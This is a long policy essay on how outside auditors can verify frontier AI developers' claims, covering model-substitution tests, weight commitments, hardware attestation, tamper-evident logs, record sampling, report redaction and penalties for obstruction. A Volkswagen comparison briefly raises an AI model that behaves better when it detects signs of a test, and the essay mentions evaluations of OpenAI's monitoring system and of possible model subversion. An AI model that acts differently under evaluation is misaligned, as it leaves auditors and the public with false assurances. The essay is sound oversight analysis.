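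Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found apparent model substitutions at 11 of 24 endpoints from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. Their fingerprinting tool asks selected questions and matches the answers to known models. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini seemed to be serving Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The two models' official scores are almost equal on graduate-level science questions (44.6% and 42.9%) but further apart on competition mathematics (14.4% and 3.3%), so an auditor who relied on the science benchmark would probably have missed the swap.

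These resellers are not frontier developers, so their conduct is weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Google would deceive an auditor. A controlled trial in which Zhang and colleagues knew the true model is more useful for audits. The two-sample test missed 18.67% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of genuine endpoints. Fingerprinting missed 5% and wrongly flagged 3%. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing the two-sample test does not certify that an endpoint is serving the right model.

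False accusations are a serious problem for an auditor, who has to keep working with the developer. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers choose different temperatures, default prompts and penalties for repeated words. It recalibrated two earlier tests to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, neither could then detect a provider that replaced 10% of the answers.

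*API-TAIL*'s own method scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A change of temperature makes the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method adjusts for that first and then counts the individual answers that still look out of place. In 13 of 16 settings, it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, and its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. But in one setting it never caught an older model from the same family. Calculating the scores also requires the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model the developer would have to run the calculation or let the auditor run it in a secure environment.

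*CertClaim* (2026) offers a more practical way to handle honest variation by writing the permitted configurations into the claim. The auditor then tests whether any one of them could explain all the answers. In an audit contract, the developer could list each system prompt, filter setting and level of compression in use. If the answers fit none of the listed configurations, the developer could not later blame the difference on an undocumented setting.

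### Using the tests in an audit

A substituted model is probably easier to detect in an audit than in the commercial cases. A reseller that replaces some answers to save money has a reason to keep the share small, while a developer that wanted to pass an audit would more likely give the auditor a safer model for every request. Even light retraining can leave a trace. Gao and colleagues retrained a Llama model on 1,000 examples, and their test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even when the new examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

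The developer controls both the audit account and any official "production" account it offers, so a match between them would not show that the auditor is testing the model customers use. The auditor should therefore also buy access as an ordinary customer, through accounts the developer cannot link to the audit, and compare responses to the same prompts. Developers' terms of service may forbid this, so a law should expressly allow it.

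Evaluators often ask for a version with the filters off, which customers would never get, so the auditor can't check it directly against a customer account. The developer should therefore also provide a third configuration, with the same model, filters and prompts that customers have. If it matches the customer account, the auditor can be fairly confident that this configuration is the public product. To establish that the unfiltered version has the same weights, the auditor still needs the developer's records or the cryptographic methods described below.

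Cheaper tests can show whether the model changed during the audit. If the developer provides token probabilities, the auditor can record them for a few short prompts and check them every day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that this could detect a single step of retraining and cost 1,000 times less than existing methods. If the developer withholds the probabilities, the auditor can look for prompts for which the model gives two next words almost equal probability. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change in the weights can change which word the model outputs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found such prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested, and their method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that used only text.

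None of these tests can rule out a difference on prompts the auditor did not try. In Goyal, Cen and Ho's experiments, a simulated developer altered individual predictions, and an auditor could not detect this from the predictions alone. Cai and colleagues describe a cruder trick, in which a provider recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the real model. An auditor should therefore use new prompts that resemble ordinary work, and should not tell the developer which ones it will use for the comparison.

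### Hashes of the weights

Cryptography can replace some of this guesswork with exact checks. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest. A developer could give the regulator the digest of the model's weights on the first day of testing. The developer would calculate the digest again on release day. If the two match, the weights are the same, and the regulator learns nothing else about them.

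A digest used this way is called a commitment, because the developer cannot later claim to have tested another file. It takes little effort to produce, but it cannot distinguish a small change from a large one. Even harmless compression produces a completely different digest. The developer should therefore commit to every version it expects to use, along with the system prompts and filter settings. A commitment also does not show whether the model is safe or how the developer trained it.

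A more serious limit is that the developer could calculate the digest of one set of weights and answer the auditor's requests with another. In theory, it could attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it, but this would be too slow for a chatbot. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which generating a proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

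### Attested hardware

Secure hardware is faster. Some chips contain a protected area, or trusted execution environment, that can calculate digests of the software and weights loaded into it. In a process called attestation, the chip signs these digests with a secret key that the manufacturer installed, and the auditor checks the signature. This can show that a particular machine loaded the committed weights.

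The slowdown from this protection seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. The protection reduced output by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service operates. Frontier models run across many chips, so the slowdown could be different for them.

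Attestation would still leave an auditor with several things to establish:

- The developer might run the attested machine for the auditor and other machines for the public. Attestation would have to cover the machines that serve customers, and each answer would need a link to the machine that produced it.
- The signature identifies the code but does not explain it. Someone has to read the code and confirm that it doesn't treat auditors differently.
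- The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and has to trust that nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would be one to four years before developers could use hardware attestation to show that an evaluated model and a deployed one are the same. It left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough or new ones would be needed. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which makes privacy software, tested secure hardware for evaluations with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. They reserve hardware attestation for their highest level of assurance, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. A law passed now should allow for attestation but not depend on it.

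### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Even perfect attestation would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software checked the speed, steering wheel position, engine running time and air pressure. If these matched the test, the car ran its pollution controls fully, and otherwise it reduced them.

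In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable emissions-measuring equipment and drove them on public roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both passed when tested on rollers in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the driving conditions for the Volkswagens' high readings.

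The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled almost 500,000 cars that December for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's diesel models for the next year without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

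The cars had the same engine and software in the laboratory as on the road, so a digest of the software would have matched in both places and a signed attestation would have been truthful. Regulators were testing the genuine product under artificial conditions. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test raises the same problem, whether or not its developer intended that behavior.

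An AI auditor can copy the road test by measuring the model's behaviour in ordinary use. The auditor could send realistic requests through customer accounts, or take a random sample of real conversations with personal details removed, and count how often the model broke the developer's rules. If the rate is 0.1% in the official test and 2% in ordinary use, the auditor should investigate even if every identity check has passed. Some of the gap could arise because people ask different questions in ordinary use. To test this, the auditor could run some of the real requests in the official test environment, much as the West Virginia researchers could compare the same cars on the road and on rollers.

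### Facebook's missing users

Records raise a different problem, because an auditor can examine every record it receives without noticing that others are missing. Social Science One, a programme that two American professors set up in 2018, arranged for Facebook to share data with academics. The main dataset covered how often users viewed, clicked on and shared tens of millions of web links. Researchers used it to study misinformation and political polarisation.

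In August 2021 Facebook published a separate report on its most widely viewed content. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared it with the academic dataset and found that the figures did not match. Facebook then acknowledged that the dataset had left out the roughly half of its US users whose political leanings it could not determine. It apologised and blamed a technical error.

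The omission was particularly harmful because the missing half of users had clear political leanings. They probably read and share different links from everyone else, so a study of the remaining users could give a misleading picture of the whole country. More data of the same kind would not have helped. A check for tampering would not have helped either, because nobody had altered the files.

Giglietto found the error because he had a second source, which also came from Facebook. The company had apparently not coordinated the two releases. An auditor should look for second sources in advance, preferably ones the developer did not prepare for outsiders.

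### A log that reveals later changes

Two kinds of tamper-evident log can show that a record has not changed since a certain date. The simpler is a hash chain, in which each digest depends on the new entry and the previous digest.

Suppose a developer tests a model four times for dangerous answers, and the failure rates are 12%, 47%, 15% and 20%. A real hash function involves too much arithmetic to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy rule: multiply the previous digest by 7, add the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. For the first entry, the previous digest is taken as zero.

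| Entry | Honest log | Digest | Altered log | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 47 | 34 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 59 | 15 | 43 |
| 4 | 20 | 45 | 20 | 30 |

After the fourth test, the developer gives the final digest, 45, to the regulator. Months later, somebody changes the embarrassing 47 in the log to 17. The auditor recalculates the chain, gets 30 instead of 45, and knows that the log has changed. Deleting or reordering entries would normally change the result too. With the toy rule, a cheat could adjust another entry to get back to 45, but a real hash function such as SHA-256 makes that practically impossible.

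An auditor who wants to check one entry in a chain has to recalculate every digest after it. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, is more convenient for long logs. With the same four entries it works like this:

1. The developer calculates a digest for each entry. Call them A, B, C and D.
2. It joins A and B and calculates the digest of the pair, AB. It does the same with C and D to get CD.
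3. It joins AB and CD and calculates one last digest, the root, which it gives to the regulator.
4. To prove that entry 3 was in the log, the developer shows the auditor entry 3, D and AB. The auditor calculates C from the entry, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD. If the result matches the regulator's root, entry 3 is genuine.

The auditor needed only two extra digests and never saw the other three entries. For a log with about a million entries, the auditor would need 20. This could settle some disputes about confidentiality, because a developer can prove that one record is authentic without revealing the others. The developer should add a random number to each entry before calculating its digest. Otherwise an outsider who saw D could guess that entry 4 was a percentage, try all 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 and find the one whose digest is D.

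Either kind of log works only if someone outside the company holds the final digest or root. Otherwise, the developer can alter an entry, recalculate the hashes and present a consistent log. A developer that sends the regulator a digest once a month can still rewrite up to a month of entries. Sending one every hour would take almost no extra work, since a digest is only a short string. The regulator should also publish the digests, so that the developer cannot show different logs to different auditors.

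But if the developer never records the second test, the log contains 12, 15 and 20, and its digests are still valid. They are also valid if an employee enters 17 instead of 47 at the start. A hash protects whatever someone put in the log, including mistakes and lies. Brundage and colleagues place tamper-evident logging across all of a developer's systems in the same long-term category as hardware attestation, but a developer could start with one log of its safety tests, which is much less work.

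### Looking for events that never reached the log

To find missing records, an auditor has to draw events from an independent source and look for each one in the log. Starting from log entries and looking for evidence that the events happened can expose invented entries, but not missing ones.

Suppose the auditor has a list of jobs from the system that bills the developer's research teams for computing time. It picks 100 test runs from the list at random, asks for the corresponding logs, and finds all 100. If a share p of the runs were missing from the logs, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives:

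p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the runs on the list are missing. Dividing 3 by the number of events checked gives the approximate upper limit.

| Events drawn | Missing from the logs | 95% upper bound on the missing share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

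The result does not require knowing the total number of runs, but it depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail.

An auditor can find gaps in a test log by comparing it with another list of events, but only if that list includes the events the log omits. If one scheduling program feeds both the billing system and the test log, a run that an engineer started by hand will be missing from both, and the two will match perfectly. Records with separate origins are better, such as invoices from a cloud computing company, electricity use or emails in which staff discuss results. Brundage and colleagues recommend accounting for all of a developer's computing power, which would expose large unrecorded runs, though they acknowledge that this is technically difficult. The auditor can also create its own events, for example by sending 100 requests through customer accounts and later checking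 that they all appear in the developer's records of that traffic.

The second assumption is that the sample is random. The developer must not choose the 100 events or know in advance which ones the auditor will check. It should deliver the complete log before the auditor draws the sample, because otherwise staff could fill gaps in the log for those events, perhaps meaning to help.

Third, the auditor must match log entries to the correct events. An entry with the right date might belong to another run of the same test. Run numbers or exact start times help, but developers do not always record them.

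Finally, the calculation gives every event equal weight. If a developer made 10,000 runs, 3% is 300 runs, enough to include every serious failure. If it had removed only the 50 worst, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 61% of the time (0.995 to the power of 100). The auditor should therefore draw a second sample from the events that matter most, such as runs in the week before a launch or runs that set off a security alert.

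A small sample is enough when many events are missing. If half are missing, a random sample of five will include at least one missing event 97% of the time. At OpenAI, METR's team needed only 15 messages to show that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. The researchers who used Facebook's data could not have run exactly this check, because the dataset contained totals for each link instead of data on individual users, but they could have compared totals, as Giglietto did.

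### The order of the checks

Some of these checks only work if the auditor prepares for them early, and others can save it from wasting weeks on the wrong model. A sensible order is:

1. **Before the audit**, the developer lists the configurations that customers use, commits to their weights and settings, and starts sending digests of its test logs to the regulator. This has to come first because a digest cannot protect anything that happened before the developer calculated it.
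2. **Also before testing**, the auditor opens customer accounts and collects answers to its own new prompts. It identifies independent sources of events and obtains copies before it asks for the logs, so that nobody has a reason to tidy them.
3. **On the first day of access**, the auditor compares the audit version with the customer version. If they differ, it asks which listed configuration explains the difference and repeats the test with that one. It should postpone expensive experiments until it has an answer.
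4. **During testing**, it runs a cheap daily check for changes. If the model changes halfway through, the auditor repeats its most important tests.
5. **When the logs arrive**, it recalculates the digests, then draws its random sample and looks for each event. It checks the digests first because they take minutes, and because an altered log would make the sample hard to interpret.
6. **After release**, it compares the public model with the one it tested and measures how the model behaves in ordinary use.

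A small audit firm could do most of this cheaply. The two-sample test needs about 500 requests, and two people could probably check 100 events in a few days if the developer's records are well organised. If the firm can do only two checks, it should compare the audit model with a customer account on the first day and draw the sample of 100 events. Neither requires the developer to adopt new technology, and together they address the two failures that would do most to invalidate the rest of the audit.

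## Reporting and redaction

A developer can give an auditor everything the auditor asks for and still weaken the audit at the reporting stage. The developer may ask for changes to the draft, remove passages before publication, write the summary that most people will read, and withhold the full text from the regulator.

Suppose an auditor samples 100 test runs and finds that six are missing from the developer's logs, all from the week before a launch. The developer reads the draft report and persuades the auditor to move this finding to an appendix. It then redacts the dates because they reveal its release schedule, and announces in its own summary that 94% of the sampled runs had complete records. Every statement is true, but readers can't tell that the gaps all fell in the most important week, and neither can the regulator if it gets the same redacted copy.

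### Illinois and section 5

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bill both let the developer publish the report. They differ mainly in who else has the full text and who can object to a redaction.

| | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who first gets the finished report | Developer | Developer and Commerce Department at the same time |
| What the public gets, within 30 days | Developer's summary and a redacted copy | The same |
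| Permitted reasons for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The first four, plus the developer's methods of preventing risk and personal privacy |
| Who can challenge a redaction | No procedure | Federal officials and participating state attorneys general |
| Must the report describe limitations? | Not expressly | Yes |

In Illinois, a redaction must be "necessary", but the developer judges this first and the state may be unable to check. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed nonetheless exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation, but they created no process for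 obtaining them.

The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only as far as the reason for the redaction allows, so a cautious lawyer could give "trade secret" as the entire explanation.

Under the Illinois Act, a developer can restrict what an auditor copies to protect "confidential business information", but it can't redact the report on that ground. A release date that is commercially sensitive but not a trade secret should therefore stay in the published copy. The developer might still keep the date from the public by using a confidentiality requirement to exclude it from the original report.

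The Act's ban on misleading statements probably covers the developer's summary too. But enforcing the ban requires someone to compare the summary with the full report, and the auditor who could do so may have promised confidentiality.

Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill solves much of this by sending the full report straight to the government. The lead assessor must also certify that the report omits no material information, which gives the licensed assessor, or IVO, a good reason to resist pressure over the draft. The report must describe material limits on access and "any limitations" on the IVO's ability to assess the developer's framework thoroughly. The second requirement is broader and would cover a shortage of time.

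The public would still depend on the developer's version, because the bill exempts reports held by the Commerce Department from freedom-of-information requests. The department can read the unredacted text when it reviews a disputed redaction, but the IVO, which knows best what is missing, can't request a review. The bill also lets the public version leave out a confidential annex. This is sensible for evidence such as attack methods, but a developer could press the IVO to put an unwelcome finding there. Requiring all findings to appear in the main report, with only sensitive evidence in the annex, would prevent this.

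Neither text specifies who may see a draft. Showing it to the developer is usually a good idea because auditors make mistakes. But the developer can then lobby for changes before the final report is finished, and delivering that report to all recipients at the same time doesn't prevent this. A law could require the developer to comment in writing and the auditor to keep the comments, so the regulator can see which ones changed a conclusion.

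### The talks over publication rights

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. As recently as October 5, the companies were asking for strict editorial control. They feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another.

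Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

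The Reuters account relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8. But Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Earlier, in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

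The table compares four other arrangements from 2026. The details come from Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and the Apollo terms that thezvi quotes.

| Outside group and subject | What the developer can remove | What the group can say about redactions |
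|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood: OpenAI's monitoring system, July to August | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad summary | Nothing independently |
| METR: how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, published in November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| METR: embedded risk assessment at Anthropic, announced in October | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | What kind of information Anthropic removed, and whether METR agrees |
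| Apollo: possible subversion by OpenAI's models, announced in November | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

For the monitoring review, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary. Withholding the full report was reasonable because details of weaknesses in a security system could help an attacker. The restriction on disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because readers can't exploit a passage just by knowing it was removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

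### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's November report on Anthropic shows the value and limits of a right to disclose redactions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates.

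Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That would worsen the risk METR was studying. The argument is plausible, but it suits Anthropic's commercial interests, so outsiders have little way to judge how much of the redaction was needed for safety.

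METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. However, it also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers could reasonably have trusted METR to report a simple count, but a second expert needs to see evidence that experts could interpret differently. A government specialist or another evaluator could have reviewed it under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing the roadmap.

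Reading a developer's private text can also reveal misleading emphasis in its public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version of its report gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was not necessarily false, but only someone who had read the private version could have corrected it.

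Some arrangements keep whole subjects out of the public report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. OpenAI has a good reason to keep details of unreleased models from its rivals, but the public has no other way to learn about these models.

### Information from employees, and three dismissals

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has a sensible basis, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it also gives OpenAI some control over findings that Apollo can't confirm in any other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

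Such conversations became more sensitive after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was that he had warned about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

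Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that the dismissals signalled to the remaining staff that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

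OpenAI stood by its claim that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI was still committed to working with outside assessors. They also said the company generally keeps employment matters private.

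*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. Contact with evaluators therefore seems to have played some part in the dismissals. The dispute is about whether the employees broke the rules and whether OpenAI had another motive. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle either question.

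According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outside groups. An auditor relies on staff to mention tests that nobody filed or warnings that a manager overruled. Before an audit begins, the developer should therefore give staff and the auditor the same written list of what employees may discuss, and the law should protect anyone who keeps to it. The list would also protect the developer, which could use it to show that an employee had discussed more than the list allowed.

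### How financial auditors treat missing evidence

Financial auditors have a standard way to report that they couldn't get enough evidence. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, which auditors in many countries follow, the type of opinion they issue depends on the kind of problem and how much of the financial statements it could affect.

| | Serious but confined to one area | Serious and pervasive |
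|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

"Pervasive" roughly means that the problem could affect the accounts as a whole. Suppose a retailer has ten warehouses and the auditor can't count the stock in one of them. If no other evidence can replace the count, the auditor might give a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that stock. If a fire has destroyed most of the company's records, the auditor would probably disclaim, which means it gives no opinion.

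The auditor doesn't have to prove that anyone hid anything. If management has restricted the audit, the auditor first asks management to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally takes the matter to the directors who oversee the company and looks for other evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor resigns where this is practical and legal, or otherwise disclaims an opinion.

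An AI auditor could follow the same steps. A refused interview about one cyberattack test might justify a qualified opinion. Missing logs for every safety test before a release would justify a disclaimer, because the auditor could say almost nothing about whether the developer had followed its framework.

The Illinois Act doesn't mention either kind of opinion, but it requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". An auditor could reasonably argue that this allows, and perhaps requires, a qualified conclusion when evidence is missing. Section 4(c) of the federal bill weakens the argument by referring instead to auditing "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods".

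Copying the labels from financial auditing would not be enough, because financial auditors have long experience of deciding what is serious or pervasive and AI auditors have almost none. Also, a developer that expects an adverse opinion may prefer to withhold the evidence and get a disclaimer, which sounds more neutral. A law should therefore treat a disclaimer that the developer caused as a failed audit.

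### The yearly platform audits

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion on compliance is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor couldn't examine a particular element or reach an opinion, its report must explain the circumstances and the reasons.

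The platform sends the report to the European Commission and its national regulator when the audit is complete, and publishes it within three months of receiving it from the auditor. It can remove confidential or security-sensitive information from the public version, but must then give both authorities the complete text and its reasons for the removals. An AI law could adopt these rules almost unchanged, which would fix the main defect in Illinois's approach while still letting the developer publish the report.

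When platforms published the first reports in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The platforms may have withheld nothing in these cases, but a count of missing conclusions would not separate them from cases where a platform refused to provide a document. The auditor's explanation is therefore more informative than the missing conclusion itself.

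### A limitation statement for an AI audit

OpenAI's terms with Apollo come closest to this in AI. OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", Mother Jones reports, but Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. A good statement would also show what the auditor asked for and how the developer responded. Here is an invented example:

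> **Limitation in the audit of Model A's cyberattack tests.** On March 2 the auditor requested the logs of every cyberattack test that the developer ran on Model A between January 5 and February 27. The developer's computing bills list 11 runs. On March 20 the developer supplied complete logs for four runs and a one-page summary of the other seven. On March 24 it declined to supply the logs for those seven, stating that they would reveal training methods. The auditor offered to read them on the developer's premises without copying them, but had received no answer when the audit ended on April 3. The auditor therefore cannot conclude that Model A stayed below the developer's cyberattack threshold in every test. This limitation does not affect the conclusions about the security of the model's weights.

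The statement shows readers that the auditor waited 18 days for partial records, that seven of the 11 logs are missing, and that the auditor proposed a safer way to read them. It contains no accusation of concealment. It also shows readers that they can still rely on the conclusions about the weights.

A developer might object that even this reveals trade secrets. A rival could learn that the developer ran 11 cyberattack tests in about eight weeks, and might guess when it planned to release the model. The public version could replace these details with "most of the logs" and "early in the year", while the regulator kept the exact figures. The developer should not be able to redact the existence of the limitation, the type of record, the length of the delay or the conclusion that the limitation weakens. These wouldn't help a competitor much, and the statement would be useless without them.

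The security objection is sometimes stronger. If a limitation statement reveals that nobody has verified a particular safeguard, attackers may try that safeguard first. Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on "responsible disclosure periods". An AI law could allow a similar delay in publishing a limitation statement, as long as the delay has a fixed end date and the regulator receives the statement immediately.

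The auditor may also badly describe a good reason the developer has for withholding a record, such as a contract with a customer. The developer should be able to correct factual errors and add a short reply beside the auditor's statement. The auditor should keep control of its own wording, since otherwise the developer could change "declined to supply" to "was unable to prioritise".

METR found that it couldn't clearly describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing the information it had agreed to protect. In such cases, an official who has read the full text could confirm in the public report that the description of a redaction is as complete as security allows. Under section 5, the Commerce Department would have the text it would need to do this, but Illinois officials might not.

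## Penalties and the incentive to obstruct

A developer may prefer an audit report that says some evidence was unavailable to one that describes what that evidence contained, so an access law also has to make the penalty for withholding evidence larger than the benefit.

### When obstruction pays

A developer that cared only about money would obstruct an audit whenever:

B > p × F + L

B is the benefit the developer expects from obstructing, p is the probability that someone proves the obstruction, F is the penalty, and L is the expected loss from a damaged reputation.

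Suppose a new model will earn its developer $5 million a day in profit. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a full audit would uncover a problem and delay the release by two weeks. Withholding the relevant logs then saves it $7 million on average (10% of 14 days at $5 million a day). If there is a 20% chance that the withholding will be proved, only a penalty above $35 million would deter a developer with no reputation to lose. At 70%, a penalty above $10 million is enough.

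Reputational damage can deter obstruction even without a fine. If proof of obstruction would drive away customers worth $50 million to the developer, a 20% chance of proof creates an expected loss of $10 million. Obstruction would then be unprofitable unless the developer gained more than $10 million from it.

Developers can't calculate precisely whether obstruction is worth the penalty, and few employees think about penalties before they answer an auditor's email. But the incentive can also work through neglect. A company that never decides to obstruct an audit may still not hire the extra engineer who would answer auditors on time, because it faces no penalty for being late.

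### Does the theory of sabotage apply?

Economists have mostly studied this incentive where a company owns something its rivals need. In 1998 Nicholas Economides analysed a monopolist that sells an input and also competes, through a subsidiary, with the firms that buy it. He found that the monopolist has an incentive to raise those firms' costs through non-price discrimination, such as worse quality or slower service, because some of their customers then switch to the subsidiary.

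Later economists called this "sabotage" and found that it is not always profitable. David Mandy's *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg* (2000) stressed that the monopolist also loses sales of the input when its rivals shrink. Sabotage pays only if the subsidiary gains more than the monopolist loses on those sales. A regulator that forces down the price of the input can make sabotage more tempting, because each lost sale costs the monopolist less.

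The theory doesn't transfer directly to AI audits. A telephone company could gain a little from every order it delayed because the orders came from competitors. An auditor isn't competing for the developer's customers, so the developer gains mainly when it delays or withholds something damaging, and it has little reason to obstruct a routine request.

The developer may also want a credible audit. A favourable report can reassure business customers, insurers and investors, but only if they believe that an unfavourable one was possible. This gives the developer a reason not to obstruct its auditor, because if it is caught, it loses the value of every favourable report.

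Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill throughout its passage, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a summary from a company that sells technology to governments. Their support is some evidence that they see value in audits. But the Act lets them choose their auditors and set the security protocols, and a company might support a mild law to head off a stricter one.

A developer's incentives can also change after it has supported an audit law. When it endorses audits, it doesn't know what they will find. Two weeks before a launch, a manager may know that one test went badly and have a bonus that depends more on the launch date than on the company's reputation in five years. A developer that wants honest audits therefore has a reason to welcome a penalty for obstruction, because it helps senior management make the rest of the company cooperate.

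The analogy with telephone companies that served their rivals is weaker than it first appears, but it holds where an audit matters most. The developer controls something the auditor needs, and sometimes does better if the auditor doesn't get it. The AI case is worse in one respect, because a telephone company earned at least some money from serving its rivals, while an auditor's request is usually just a cost to the developer.

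### What withholding access could cost

The table applies each text's maximum penalty to the example above, in which obstruction saves the developer $7 million and has a 20% chance of being proven. It assumes that the developer withholds the logs for 20 days before the launch and then hands them over, and that this counts as a violation.

| Text | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it | Expected cost in the example |
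|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | $0.2 million to $0.6 million |
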